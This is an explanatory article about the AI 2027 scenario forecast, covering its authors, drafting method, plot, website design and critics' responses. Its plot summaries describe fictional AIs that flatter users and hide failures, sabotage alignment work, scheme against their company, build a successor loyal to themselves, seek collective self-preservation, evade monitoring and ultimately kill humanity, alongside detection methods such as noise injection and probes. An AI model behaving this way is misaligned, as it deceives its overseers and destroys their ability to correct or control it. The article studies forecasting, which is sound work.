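# AI 2027: how the scenario was told as a story, and how readers and forecasters responded

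## What is AI 2027 and what happens in it?

AI 2027 is a forecast of the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI), written as a story with dates. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published it online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By September 2027, a company has built an AI that is better than any human at AI research and is working against the company. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, and both lead within months to an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity in 2030, and in the other, a small group of people keeps control.

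*AI 2027* is a *scenario forecast*, which describes one detailed, dated sequence of events that its authors consider plausible. Forecasts more often give a probability for a single event and leave open how the world gets there. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and that they meant to fill that gap.

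### The authors

Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left in 2024. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a similar but shorter scenario that the team cites as evidence that the method can work. They credit it with anticipating sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander listed some of its errors in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo had expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen.

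Lifland, a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, described how the work was divided to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision and supplied much of the high-level narrative. Larsen, who had founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, joined around mid-2024. He did a lot of the late drafting while Lifland worked on the research papers on timelines and takeoff. Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time and wrote the forecasts of computing power and security.

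Alexander joined as a volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. The others wrote on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours." On Astral Codex Ten, however, Alexander disclaimed credit for the forecast and even for most of the writing.

### Terms the story relies on

The AIs in the story are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from *model weights*, an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, but still needs a great many chips to run it.

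Developers don't write an AI's behaviour directly, so they can't directly set its goals either. A company can write down the goals and rules it wants, train the model on them, and then watch what the model does. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. AI 2027 describes a milder and a worse case. The fictional system Agent-3 flatters people and is honest only about things that training could check, but it does not plot against anyone. Its successor, Agent-4, understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve its own. AI 2027 calls this worse case adversarial misalignment.

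The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of algorithmic progress in one week, even after allowing for the time experiments take to run. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms account for about half of all AI progress and that the other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI as a whole improve about 5.5 times faster, the average of 10 for algorithms and 1 for computing power (AI 2027 gives the figure as about 5).

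Progress would also eventually reach hard limits, even with a high multiplier. In an example from AI 2027, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year under human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but this would happen perhaps five to ten times before hard limits stopped it.

A *superhuman coder* is an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the research papers that accompany the story, sets two numerical thresholds. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and the agents must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the authors call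 research taste.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing humans at every cognitive task. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, in a loop often called an intelligence explosion. In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts nine months.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
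| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

### The story

In mid-2025 companies are selling AI agents, programs that do tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents make many mistakes and few people use them, but programmers already find the specialised ones useful. OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field, builds the largest datacenters in the world and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 helps it make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. China, short of chips, begins to pool its AI companies around the invented DeepCent, which is about six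 months behind OpenBrain. By the end of 2026 AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress, but the company doesn't release it. In February China steals its weights. The US President responds with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. In March Agent-3 becomes the first superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, and algorithmic progress reaches 4 times its pace without AI, then 10 times by June, when most of the company's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. OpenBrain starts selling a cheaper version in July. In August the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacenters as a last resort.

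In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

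In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid a public outcry, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4, and the reader chooses which side wins.

In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which builds its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and then of the government. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, use a peace treaty as cover to replace themselves with a joint successor. In 2030 that AI kills humanity with biological weapons.

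In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee cuts off communication between Agent-4's copies, catches them contradicting one another, and shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain takes over most of its American rivals' compute and builds safer models, starting with one whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and a deal with China follows. A committee of about ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI.

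### What the authors say the text is

In the online foreword, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario a "best guess" and says its goal is "predictive accuracy". The foreword to the PDF edition includes the caveat that "much of this is guesswork".

Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write their best guess about the largest questions: when takeoff happens, whether the AIs are misaligned, and how far governments get involved. They also had to invent smaller details, each of which they knew was unlikely. For instance, the goals they gave the misaligned AIs were one hypothesis among several, and Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

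The AI 2027 team did not simply pick the most likely event at every step, because that would have produced a story with too few shocks. An event with a 3% chance each month, to use Lifland's figure, is never the most likely thing to happen in any one month, but it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years (1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52). Lifland thought in hindsight that the team should probably have included more such events.

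*AI 2027* presents its forecast with less confidence as the story goes on, though the AI Futures Project is not entirely consistent about where the confidence drops. The scenario says the forecast becomes much less grounded after the end of 2026. Up to then, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI is speeding up its own development, and *AI 2027* says progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. However, the project's *About Us* page puts the last moment that feels close to a robust prediction in April 2027. By the committee vote in October, *AI 2027* compares forecasting to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

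They also say that they recommend neither ending. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they reject many of the decisions people make in both branches. They later published their own proposals in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade.

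### Mode and median

How much the authors meant by the year in the title depends on a statistical distinction, one that later caused a good deal of confusion in the press. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they define the *mode* as the single most likely year for a milestone to arrive. The *median* is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The two can lie years apart, as in this invented forecast for some AI milestone:

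| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 84% |
| Later or never | 16% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as a 20% probability. Yet this forecaster thinks it 70% likely that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2027. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2029, so that is the median. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed. The milestone cannot arrive earlier than the present, but it can be delayed by decades, and those late years together make the median later even though none of them is likely on its own.

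The team's actual forecasts for the superhuman coder had medians of 2030 (Lifland) and 2028 (Jurkovic). Lifland's 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's ran from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), a later milestone at which AI matches top human experts in every area, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

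Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, shortly before publication. The team kept the story's timeline because 2027 was still the single year he thought most likely and because, as Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten, it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the futures the team considered would unfold more slowly.

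## How and why was the forecast written as a story?

### The 2021 forerunner

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario began at a two-day online workshop that he held in June 2021 with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked participants to write "vignettes", plausible future histories that concentrate on AI, then read one another's, point out the implausible parts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?") and revise. The workshop required neither literary merit nor realistic views.

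Some people, including Kokotajlo, interpreted the task as starting from the present and attaching dates to events. AI 2027 grew out of this approach. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in *Forecasts vs. Fiction* (2025) that many others treated the task as a fiction exercise and invented a character, such as a woman who spends a day in 2035 talking to her AI husband.

Kokotajlo expanded his own vignette into *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most authors begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold forwards and aren't designed to entertain anyone or prove a point. He also admitted that he had made up much of the story, and that at numerous points he kept a development that seemed implausible to him because he couldn't think of a more plausible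 one.

Working year by year led him to questions he says he wouldn't otherwise have asked. By 2026 in the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, so he had to decide what the chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that some companies would train them to deny having any, but that users would find this boring and look for ways around it. The companies would then settle for having the chatbots give a disclaimer before talking about their feelings.

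Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to superhuman AI and beyond. But in his draft chapter for 2027, AI was starting to automate research, and the future was so uncertain that he "chickened out" and deleted the chapter, he told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. The cut changed how people read the rest. In a later comment under *What 2026 Looks Like*, he wrote that many readers who expected such AI to be more than 20 years away had probably found the story about right, without noticing that its trends led to an AI takeover in 2027. The success of the 2021 piece is therefore evidence of his skill at forecasting the years before AI speeds up its own development, but much weaker evidence for the part of AI 2027 that made it famous.

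### Drafting AI 2027

Kokotajlo guessed that the 2021 piece took him two months of half-time work. AI 2027 took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. Lifland said in Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, that they started in January 2024. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. Alexander told Patel that the scenario was still "a giant, giant spreadsheet" when he first read it.

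Whenever the draft reached what Kokotajlo called the really crazy parts of 2027, the team stopped writing and played *tabletop exercises*, games in which people act as governments, companies and AIs. The AI Futures Project's public version lasts four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. Most games end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The project says about 25 exercises informed the story, and it had run more than 30 by launch.

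The team considered turning one game directly into the scenario, but decided to write their own and borrow ideas from the games. Kokotajlo's favourite example, which he described to Sun, began when a player proposed using advanced AI to build a lie detector that works on humans. The American and Chinese leaders could then agree on a treaty, because each side could question the other's cabinet every day about cheating. The president also used the machine to test the loyalty of his own people, and many failed, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that game.

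Games like this are good for finding out what people might do with very capable AI. They aren't evidence that such AI will arrive in 2027, because the organisers, at least in the published version, give the players a superhuman coder at the start.

The draft that became AI 2027 dates from December 2024. At the end of that month, the team sent it out for the largest of several rounds of review, and more than 100 people commented. The team also held whiteboard sessions with specialists and asked congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks about the politics. The AI Futures Project thanks reviewers by name, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models. Being thanked for reviewing a draft does not necessarily mean that someone supported the forecast.

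Comments could not settle who would win the 2028 election. The story has the sitting Vice President winning, but Kokotajlo told Sun that nobody he asked knew who would win, so the team picked its best guess and readers shouldn't read much into it. The long drafting period removed some other guesses. The team avoided predicting the 2024 election by publishing after it. Kokotajlo recalls that an earlier draft had California passing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. The bill failed, and the published story has essentially no meaningful regulation of AI.

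### What the rewriting could change

Alexander told Patel that the heads of AI companies were predicting superintelligence within five years or so, while the public saw chatbots that could do little more than run a web search. People found the prediction crazy because they couldn't picture anything in between. His rewriting was meant to supply the "transitional fossils", month by month, and, as a fiction writer would put it, "make it feel earned". He considered this easy compared with getting the forecast right.

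"We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging," Lifland said in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, a reprint of a *New York Times* column from the week of the launch. The forecasters were still at work when Alexander joined, before the December draft existed. The column simplifies this slightly, describing a group that spent nearly a year on its predictions and then brought in a writer to turn them into a narrative. The authors' accounts agree that the forecasters chose the events, the dates and what the AIs could do, and that Alexander made the text flow.

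Rewriting a forecast can make it more or less convincing without changing any of its dates. In the passage on late 2026, people wonder how big AI will be: "Bigger than smartphones? Bigger than fire?" Nobody could score those lines as right or wrong, but they make the public mood feel real. Even an inaccurate story can make its events seem justified, so a reader who finishes AI 2027 feeling that each step follows from the one before may be responding to the research, the prose or both, and has to look outside the narrative to find out which.

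### The authors' case for scenarios

Researchers had already published estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how fast it would improve afterward, along with essays for and against government involvement. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that he could not find a concrete account of how these pieces would fit together. He thinks people should still extrapolate trends and make bets, but that a story complements the other work by showing whether its conclusions are compatible.

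The authors complain that claims about the future are "frustratingly vague", and a vague claim is hard to check, even for the person who holds it. Kokotajlo said that he and many others had tried to write down how they expected things to go and found contradictions in their own views. At exercises that he and Lifland ran, several people wrote out the advances they expected soon, followed by an ellipsis and then the arrival of superintelligence 15 years later. On rereading, they decided that it couldn't take that long given what they had already described, and shortened their timelines.

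Lifland helped write up one such event in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024). Participants wrote five-stage scenarios running from the present to superintelligence. They then met in groups of three and considered when they would expect superintelligence if they had seen the early stages of someone else's scenario come true. Nearly all of the 23 people who answered a feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and people generally got more from the writing than from the discussion.

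This is decent evidence that writing a scenario changes what people think, but it doesn't show that their new forecasts are better. The exercise may even push people towards shorter timelines for a bad reason. It is hard to write about a year when little happens, so a writer who runs out of material may bring the next milestone forward.

The authors also argue that describing the full picture reveals connections. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a private scenario in which one company pulled ahead and began automating its research. He realised that rivals a few months behind would then have a reason to demand regulation and transparency, since they were no longer winning. Alexander had been thinking about AI for more than a decade, but told Patel that reading a specific story made the worry about an arms race with China much more concrete for him.

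Specific stories should also make it easier to disagree. Kokotajlo told Sun that if two people each write a dated scenario, they can find where the scenarios diverge and wait to see who was right. A critic can accept AI 2027 up to the step that seems wrong and write a different continuation from there, without repeating the AI Futures Project's research. To encourage this, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

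The call for alternatives went badly at first. By mid-2025 the team had received about 15 scenarios, and Kokotajlo thought most were poor. In one, life was normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a datacenter and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. Kokotajlo most wanted to hear from optimists inside the AI companies, and asked them for at least a tenth of the detail in AI 2027. He had hoped that a whole tree of scenarios would stop readers from treating any one of them as certain, and the shortage of good ones made that harder.

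Disagreement over single claims worked better. Under the AI Futures Project's launch post on the forum LessWrong, a programmer objected that AI agents were useless for real software work, though the story's figures put them at a professional level. One of the authors replied that the figures placed the agents of mid-2025 at the bottom of the professional range, but he was inclined to agree and suggested lowering the starting level to that of an amateur. The programmer could not have made this objection to a vaguer forecast about "increasingly capable" agents.

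Kokotajlo told Sun he worried that AI companies might quote AI 2027 to investors, or use the scenario's Chinese rival as an excuse to cut corners on safety, and that this kept him up at night a bit. He published it because he thought the companies would find a justification anyway and the public needed to know where AI was heading. The team has continued to write scenarios. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they were mostly working on their "next big scenario".

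### Is it a forecast or fiction?

Some critics have dismissed AI 2027 as science fiction, and the *New York Times* column called it "rigorously researched science fiction". Kokotajlo replied to Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while a scenario forecast is an attempt to guess what will happen. He added that his team had done a great deal of research to get it right. AI 2027 may entertain people and persuade them that AI is dangerous, but he said its authors did not choose the events for those purposes.

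Much of the text fits this account. It has no main character, and it stops to define the progress multiplier and give the power consumption of datacenters. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Footnotes* gives the agents of mid-2025 scores of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. These numbers don't advance the plot, but they meant the authors could be publicly proved wrong within months.

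Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending was harder to write than the race ending because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. Kokotajlo had described this approach in 2021 as writing a story backwards. One LessWrong reader who greatly admired AI 2027 complained that the slowdown ending too readily casts alignment researchers as the wise heroes who save the day.

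Another reader asked why Agent-4 lets the humans catch it and cut off its shared memory without resisting, when it knows how OpenBrain looks for misalignment and helps run the company's cybersecurity. An author replied, in the same discussion of the AI Futures Project's post, that he had thought of this objection but kept the scene because it could make sense in several ways. Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that the reader could also treat the point as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending. His replies show that the scene is possible, but to support a forecast they would have to show that it is likely, or at least more likely than the alternatives.

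Kokotajlo's distinction also doesn't solve the problem of selection. The column in The Star warns that authors who want to hold people's attention may miss boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well and causes little trouble. Sincere forecasters face this problem too, because they still have to fill each month with something worth telling. The distinction describes what the authors were trying to do, and for most of the text there is good reason to believe him, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded.

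He also distinguishes predicting from recommending. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they were not trying to bring about the future they describe, and they hope it does not happen.

### How the page separates story from argument

The authors published AI 2027 as a website partly so that they could add what Kokotajlo called "cool gadgets and widgets". Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, designed and built the site. The main narrative is in plain present tense. Expandable boxes explain concepts and defend assumptions, and footnotes give numbers, sources and doubts. A panel beside the text shows figures, including the progress multiplier, that update as the reader scrolls. The site also links to the research papers.

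The section on late 2026 uses most of these layers within a few paragraphs:

| Part of the page | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Narrative | The Department of Defense increases its direct contracting with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy slows integration |
| Footnote | The department uses an Other Transaction Authority contract with a DX rating |
| Graphic | OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, spends $40 billion on compute and needs 6 gigawatts of power |
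| Expandable box | The forecast is much less grounded after 2026, because AI begins to speed up its own development |

An Other Transaction Authority contract lets the department avoid many of its usual procurement rules, and DX is the highest priority rating for defence orders. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the same footnote that they are "not at all confident" this is the most likely way to finance the work, and that they chose something specific "for the sake of concreteness". The layers work well here because the important prediction, that the military will buy more from the leading AI company, is in the narrative, and the arbitrary detail is in the footnote with the warning about it.

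Elsewhere, AI 2027 makes strong claims in the main text and qualifies them in footnotes. It describes AIs that understand things and acquire "drives" in training. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland invite readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands", and call the passage on drives partly speculation about a "terribly controversial and confusing" subject. Readers who skip the footnotes get a more confident theory of AI minds than the authors hold.

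The layers can also be hard to reconcile. The box after the late 2026 section describes AI going from roughly a research engineer's level to surpassing all humans during 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". But according to the first footnote, the authors' median dates were later than the story's. Perhaps the box refers only to how long the takeoff lasts and the footnote to when it happens, but readers have to work that out themselves.

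The narrative has changed since publication. In the copy the AI Futures Project posted at launch, the Department of Defense "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain. In the current website version, the department is "quietly but significantly" scaling up this contracting, which implies that some contracts already existed. Anyone scoring the forecast against events should check which version they are reading.

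Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland, listened to part of the story at 1.25 times normal speed while running, without the graphics. Kokotajlo told him the best way to read it was on the website.

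## Why does the story follow one invented company?

The AI Futures Project says it invented OpenBrain, the company in AI 2027, "to avoid singling out any one existing company". It gives this reason in a bracketed note when OpenBrain first appears, in the section set in late 2025, and adds that OpenBrain's competitors are 3–9 months behind.

AI 2027 gives its leading company an invented name, which doesn't change the forecast. It also puts that company months ahead of everyone else, which is a prediction about the industry, and much of the plot depends on that lead. The team could have invented three almost equally advanced companies instead, as a later scenario on its own blog did.

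In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan that, as he remembers it, OpenAI was probably ahead when work began in early 2024, and the default was to predict that this would continue. Closer to publication, the team noticed that other companies were catching up, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have required further changes throughout the scenario. They kept the year in the title for a similar reason. Because a detailed story takes weeks to revise, rather than the minute needed to change a probability, the format made the forecast slower to respond to news.

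Lifland now thinks the team could have foreseen a close race. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from its head start in using far more compute than anyone else. He said that if the team had guessed that compute would not stay concentrated, they should also have guessed that the race would be close. Compute is spread fairly widely in the story. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI-relevant compute and American companies as a whole have 70%, so the other American companies have two and a half times as much as OpenBrain.

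### The people are types and the models are characters

AI 2027 identifies almost all of its characters only by office or role: the President, OpenBrain's CEO, the General Secretary in Beijing, the safety team, a staffer who drafts a memo. Two of them get a trace of personality. The President is used to flatterers who later betray him, so he wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing, which explains why China doesn't commit fully to AI until mid-2026. The safety team has no personality, but Kokotajlo and Lifland give its size in a footnote. Of the 200 OpenBrain researchers who know what Agent-2 can do, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment.

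Types are easier to forecast than people, because an analyst can work out what a president would want in a given situation without knowing who the president is. But in a crisis that lasts a few weeks, a lot may depend on who it is. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, thought the team was wrong to expect sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. The AI Futures Project granted that the quality of the administration's policy varied wildly, but replied that the recent move against selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China showed that officials could sometimes take good advice. That is fair about one decision, but the President in the story is sensible nearly all the time. Just before China steals Agent-2, for example, he hears his options, defers to his advisers and chooses a moderate course.

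The story follows the models from month to month, and they have more personality than the people do. The AI Futures Project compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Agent-3 tells white lies to flatter its users and covers up its failures. Agent-4 resembles a CEO who obeys regulations only as far as he must and daydreams about someone abolishing them. Readers can tell from the numbers which model is newer and stronger. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that OpenBrain would really release models more often than the story shows, but they left out the smaller releases for brevity.

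In September 2027, people inside OpenBrain start saying "Agent-4 did this" or "Agent-4 thinks that" to mean all 300,000 copies together, and the narrative does the same from then on. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the usage in a footnote because the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and far less divided into factions. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, since research constantly requires it and resisting would get in the way. But the collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, for the same reasons that companies and bureaucracies do. Survival and influence help with everything else they want, and those that don't seek them tend to lose out to competitors.

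This is a reasonable argument for a shorthand, but other footnotes by Kokotajlo and Lifland weaken it. Because the copies think so fast, the collective lives through about a decade of history in two months, and ideas spread and mutate within it. Agent-5's collective later lives through about a century in six months, in which institutions rise and fall and new ideologies form. It's hard to see why a society with that much history would stay free of factions. The slowdown ending also depends on copies contradicting one another once the humans cut their communication, so their unity depends at least partly on being able to talk. "Agent-4 wants" is easy to read and may be roughly right, but it assumes the copies would act as a single character, which is still an open question.

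### What one protagonist makes easy, and what it leaves out

AI 2027 follows one company, so readers have only one chain of models to track, in which each model speeds up the research that produces the next. With three companies, the story would have needed three chains and an account of who copied whom at every step. A single vote could not have settled the ending either, since a company that voted to slow down would still have had American rivals.

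Everyone else gets very little space. This is nearly all that the AI Futures Project and its footnotes have to say, before October 2027, about the actors outside OpenBrain, Washington and Beijing:

| Actor | Role in the story |
|---|---|
| Other American AI companies | Match an older OpenBrain model in early 2026. In July 2027 they release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January, and push too late for rules to slow it down |
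| Developers of open-weights models, which anyone can download | One of their models matches the same older OpenBrain model in early 2026 |
| Russia | Tries to steal Agent-2 and fails |
| Britain | Has a deal to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external deployment. It gets limited access to Agent-3 in August 2027 with other close allies |
| European Union | Lags behind because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there |

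The open models are the most serious omission. In July 2027 an outside evaluator trains Agent-3-mini, the cheaper public version of Agent-3, on publicly available biological weapons data. The model looks frighteningly good at guiding an amateur through making a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists who had the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. AI 2027 leaves the threat there because the model resists misuse as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers. But in early 2026 an open model had matched OpenBrain's latest public model from only months earlier. If open models stayed that close, terrorists could download something comparable to Agent-3-mini within months of its release. The authors may have had reasons to think the gap would widen, but they don't give any in the story.

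Lifland told Filan that a closer race would change the scenario in various ways, probably including a smaller gap between what companies have internally and what the public can see. In AI 2027 that gap is often at least a few months, which is one reason most people keep underestimating the pace of progress. Harms had also predicted that companies would release models as good as Agent-3 instead of keeping them in-house, which a company with close rivals has more reason to do.

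Lifland also said that companies that don't trust one another might race harder, which is bad for safety. But several companies could check one another's power, which he thought would make it at least a bit less likely that a small group ends up in control. He added that this benefit might disappear if a government favours one company. If officials use that company's AIs all the time and do what its CEO wants, it can probably crush competitors whose models are nearly as good.

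The number of companies also affects what a misaligned AI would do. Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain because OpenBrain has the chips and is winning the government's trust, so taking over the company leads to taking over the country. Filan suggested on AXRP that this plan looks weaker if three companies are evenly matched, since each AI might then reach only a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure, because he suspected officials would trust one company above the rest. He also thought rivals' AIs could make escape harder by helping to hunt for rogue copies. But if those AIs were aligned and could prove that another AI wasn't, escape might be that AI's best remaining option.

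### Is a lead of 3–9 months realistic?

Harms objected that the team had assumed too quickly that a single American company would lead. The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that a fast enough intelligence explosion turns a small lead in time into a big gap in capability.

The story's progress multipliers show how this would work. In January 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 3, so a rival one month behind lacks about three months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary human pace. By September the multiplier is about 50, and the same one-month delay amounts to more than four years of ordinary progress. The gap has grown, though the rival hasn't slowed down, because OpenBrain now makes more progress each month.

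That answers only part of the objection, because the rival still reaches the same level a month later unless the leader uses that month to shut the others out. Lifland suggested to Filan that the leader might buy chips from companies with weaker AIs, since the chips would be worth far more to it, or use its AIs to lobby the government, though he said this was an intuition that might be wrong. The argument also needs a fast takeoff, since a month's lead matters less in a slower one. By August 2026, Lifland's median for the time from an automated coder (a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder) to superintelligence was two years.

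A company's lead also shrinks when its secrets leak. In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's employees are still going to parties and sharing houses with people from other AI companies in May 2027, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. AI 2027 treats this mainly as a problem of Chinese spying, but the housemates from rival companies are best placed to use what they hear.

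The real race has been closer than the one in the story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that a few companies were "jockeying for the lead" at the beginning of 2026. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all at the frontier, and none dominates the others as OpenBrain dominates its rivals. Lifland said in August that the team now definitely considers a close race more likely than it used to.

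The number of months separating the three is harder to estimate, because public releases show only when a company chose to sell a model, which it may have had for some time. In the story, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 and is still keeping it in-house in May, so someone comparing products would think the race closer than it is. A real company could also be holding back a model. The public record is therefore stronger evidence against a nine-month lead than against a three-month one.

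Steven Veld wrote the 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* as part of a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape it, according to its acknowledgements. Veld keeps OpenBrain in the lead but gives it two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind at the start of 2027. As Lifland described it, a misaligned AI arranges its own theft by China and makes it look like ordinary espionage, a plot turn that would make little sense in the original. At about 6,000 words, the story shows that a scenario with several leading companies can be read in half an hour.

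### Is AI 2027 free marketing?

Some critics think the choice of protagonist helps the AI companies. A blogger who writes as SE Gyges argued in the essay *AGI: Probably Not 2027* that OpenBrain is OpenAI with a new name and that the scenario reads like a funding pitch for OpenAI.

OpenBrain's resemblance to OpenAI is easy to see. The story's chart of training runs goes from GPT-3 and GPT-4 straight to Agent-1. OpenBrain calls the document of rules for its models a "Spec", which Kokotajlo and Lifland note is OpenAI's word for what Anthropic calls a constitution. OpenBrain's alignment plan follows one by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led a safety team at OpenAI. In the exchange published as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a commenter called S.K. replied that the plot would work just as well with another company in OpenBrain's place. Gyges disagreed, saying that Google, for example, would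 be more likely to use a greatly improved model internally and less likely to sell it to the public. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself but sells cheaper versions. The invented name does little to avoid singling out OpenAI, because most informed readers will recognise the company.

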